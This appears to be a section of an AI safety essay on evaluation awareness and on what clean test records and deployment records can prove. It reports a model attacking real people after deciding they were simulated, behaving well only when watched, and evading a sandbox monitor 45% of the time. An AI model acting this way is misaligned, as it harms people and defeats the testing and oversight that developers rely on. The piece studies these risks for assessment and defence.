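Evaluation awareness weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacking real people by reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

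Another reply is that few dangerous models would be so strategic. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, while the other nine would eventually fail. Clean tests could then raise the assessor's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to at most 91%, the same limit as in the earlier example with a 10% chance that nobody was recording crashes. To be more confident than that, the assessor needs a reason other than clean tests to think that fewer than one in ten dangerous models are strategic.

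Researchers can also try to measure the dependence directly by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, or by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research reports that testers used the second method on Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need the access to do the same. If the model still behaved well across a wide range of such changes, an assessor could justify a much lower value of *a*.

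Finally, a developer could monitor every use, so that future conditions match those of the tests. A model that behaves well whenever it is watched would then be safe in practice, even if it might misbehave when unwatched. This is the most practical reply for now, but it only works if the monitors are hard to evade, and 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox got past a monitor without setting off an alarm.

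Real service is better evidence than tests on this point because it is what the assessor wants to know about, but developers see less of what happens there. A convincing record needs both realistic use and a high chance that failures are reported.

### Conditions that developers could meet

Developers could freeze a version of a model for as long as a customer needs it. They would also have to freeze the model's instructions, tools and safeguards, since a new tool can create new ways to fail. But freezing a model also keeps its known faults in place. A customer who had frozen Mythos 5 would have missed any real improvement in Mythos 5.2. One solution is to keep using the old version while the new one performs the same tasks without the power to act on its decisions, so that the new version builds up its own record before it takes over.

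A record without failures would be stronger evidence if the model did only a narrow task. For example, a company might use a frozen model to read invoices and propose payments, starting afresh each time. If the model handled 10,000 invoices a day, and a person or an independent program checked every proposal, a month without a serious error would cover 300,000 invoices and give an upper bound of one error per 100,000. A simple program could limit the damage from any remaining errors by blocking payments to unfamiliar accounts. The record would not show that the same model writes software reliably, but the company would not need to know that to use it for invoices.

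Staged release can extend such a record gradually, supported by the confidence bootstrapping proposed for driverless cars. For agents, the stages should limit both what the model is allowed to do and how many people use it. An agent might first only read files, then make changes that people can undo, and only later take irreversible actions. Each new permission brings situations that the earlier stages did not test, so it should start with few users even if the previous stage had millions.

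Developers can measure reporting sensitivity by planting failures. If they insert 100 realistic violations into their logs and the monitors find 80, the sensitivity for violations of that kind is about 80%. They would need to repeat this with each new model and have someone outside the monitoring team design the violations.

Shared near-miss reports are the cheapest of these measures. AISI gave one example after its July incident, when it published a report and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then described the tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests that the institute introduced, so that others could copy them. A regular reporting system would also need a common definition of a near miss and a count of the tasks performed, so that people could calculate a rate. Companies might report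 more freely to a body that removed their names, as NASA does for pilots. The Next Web reported that breaches at three AI laboratories all involved tests from the same vendor, so a prompt warning from the first laboratory to notice could have helped the other two check their own tests.
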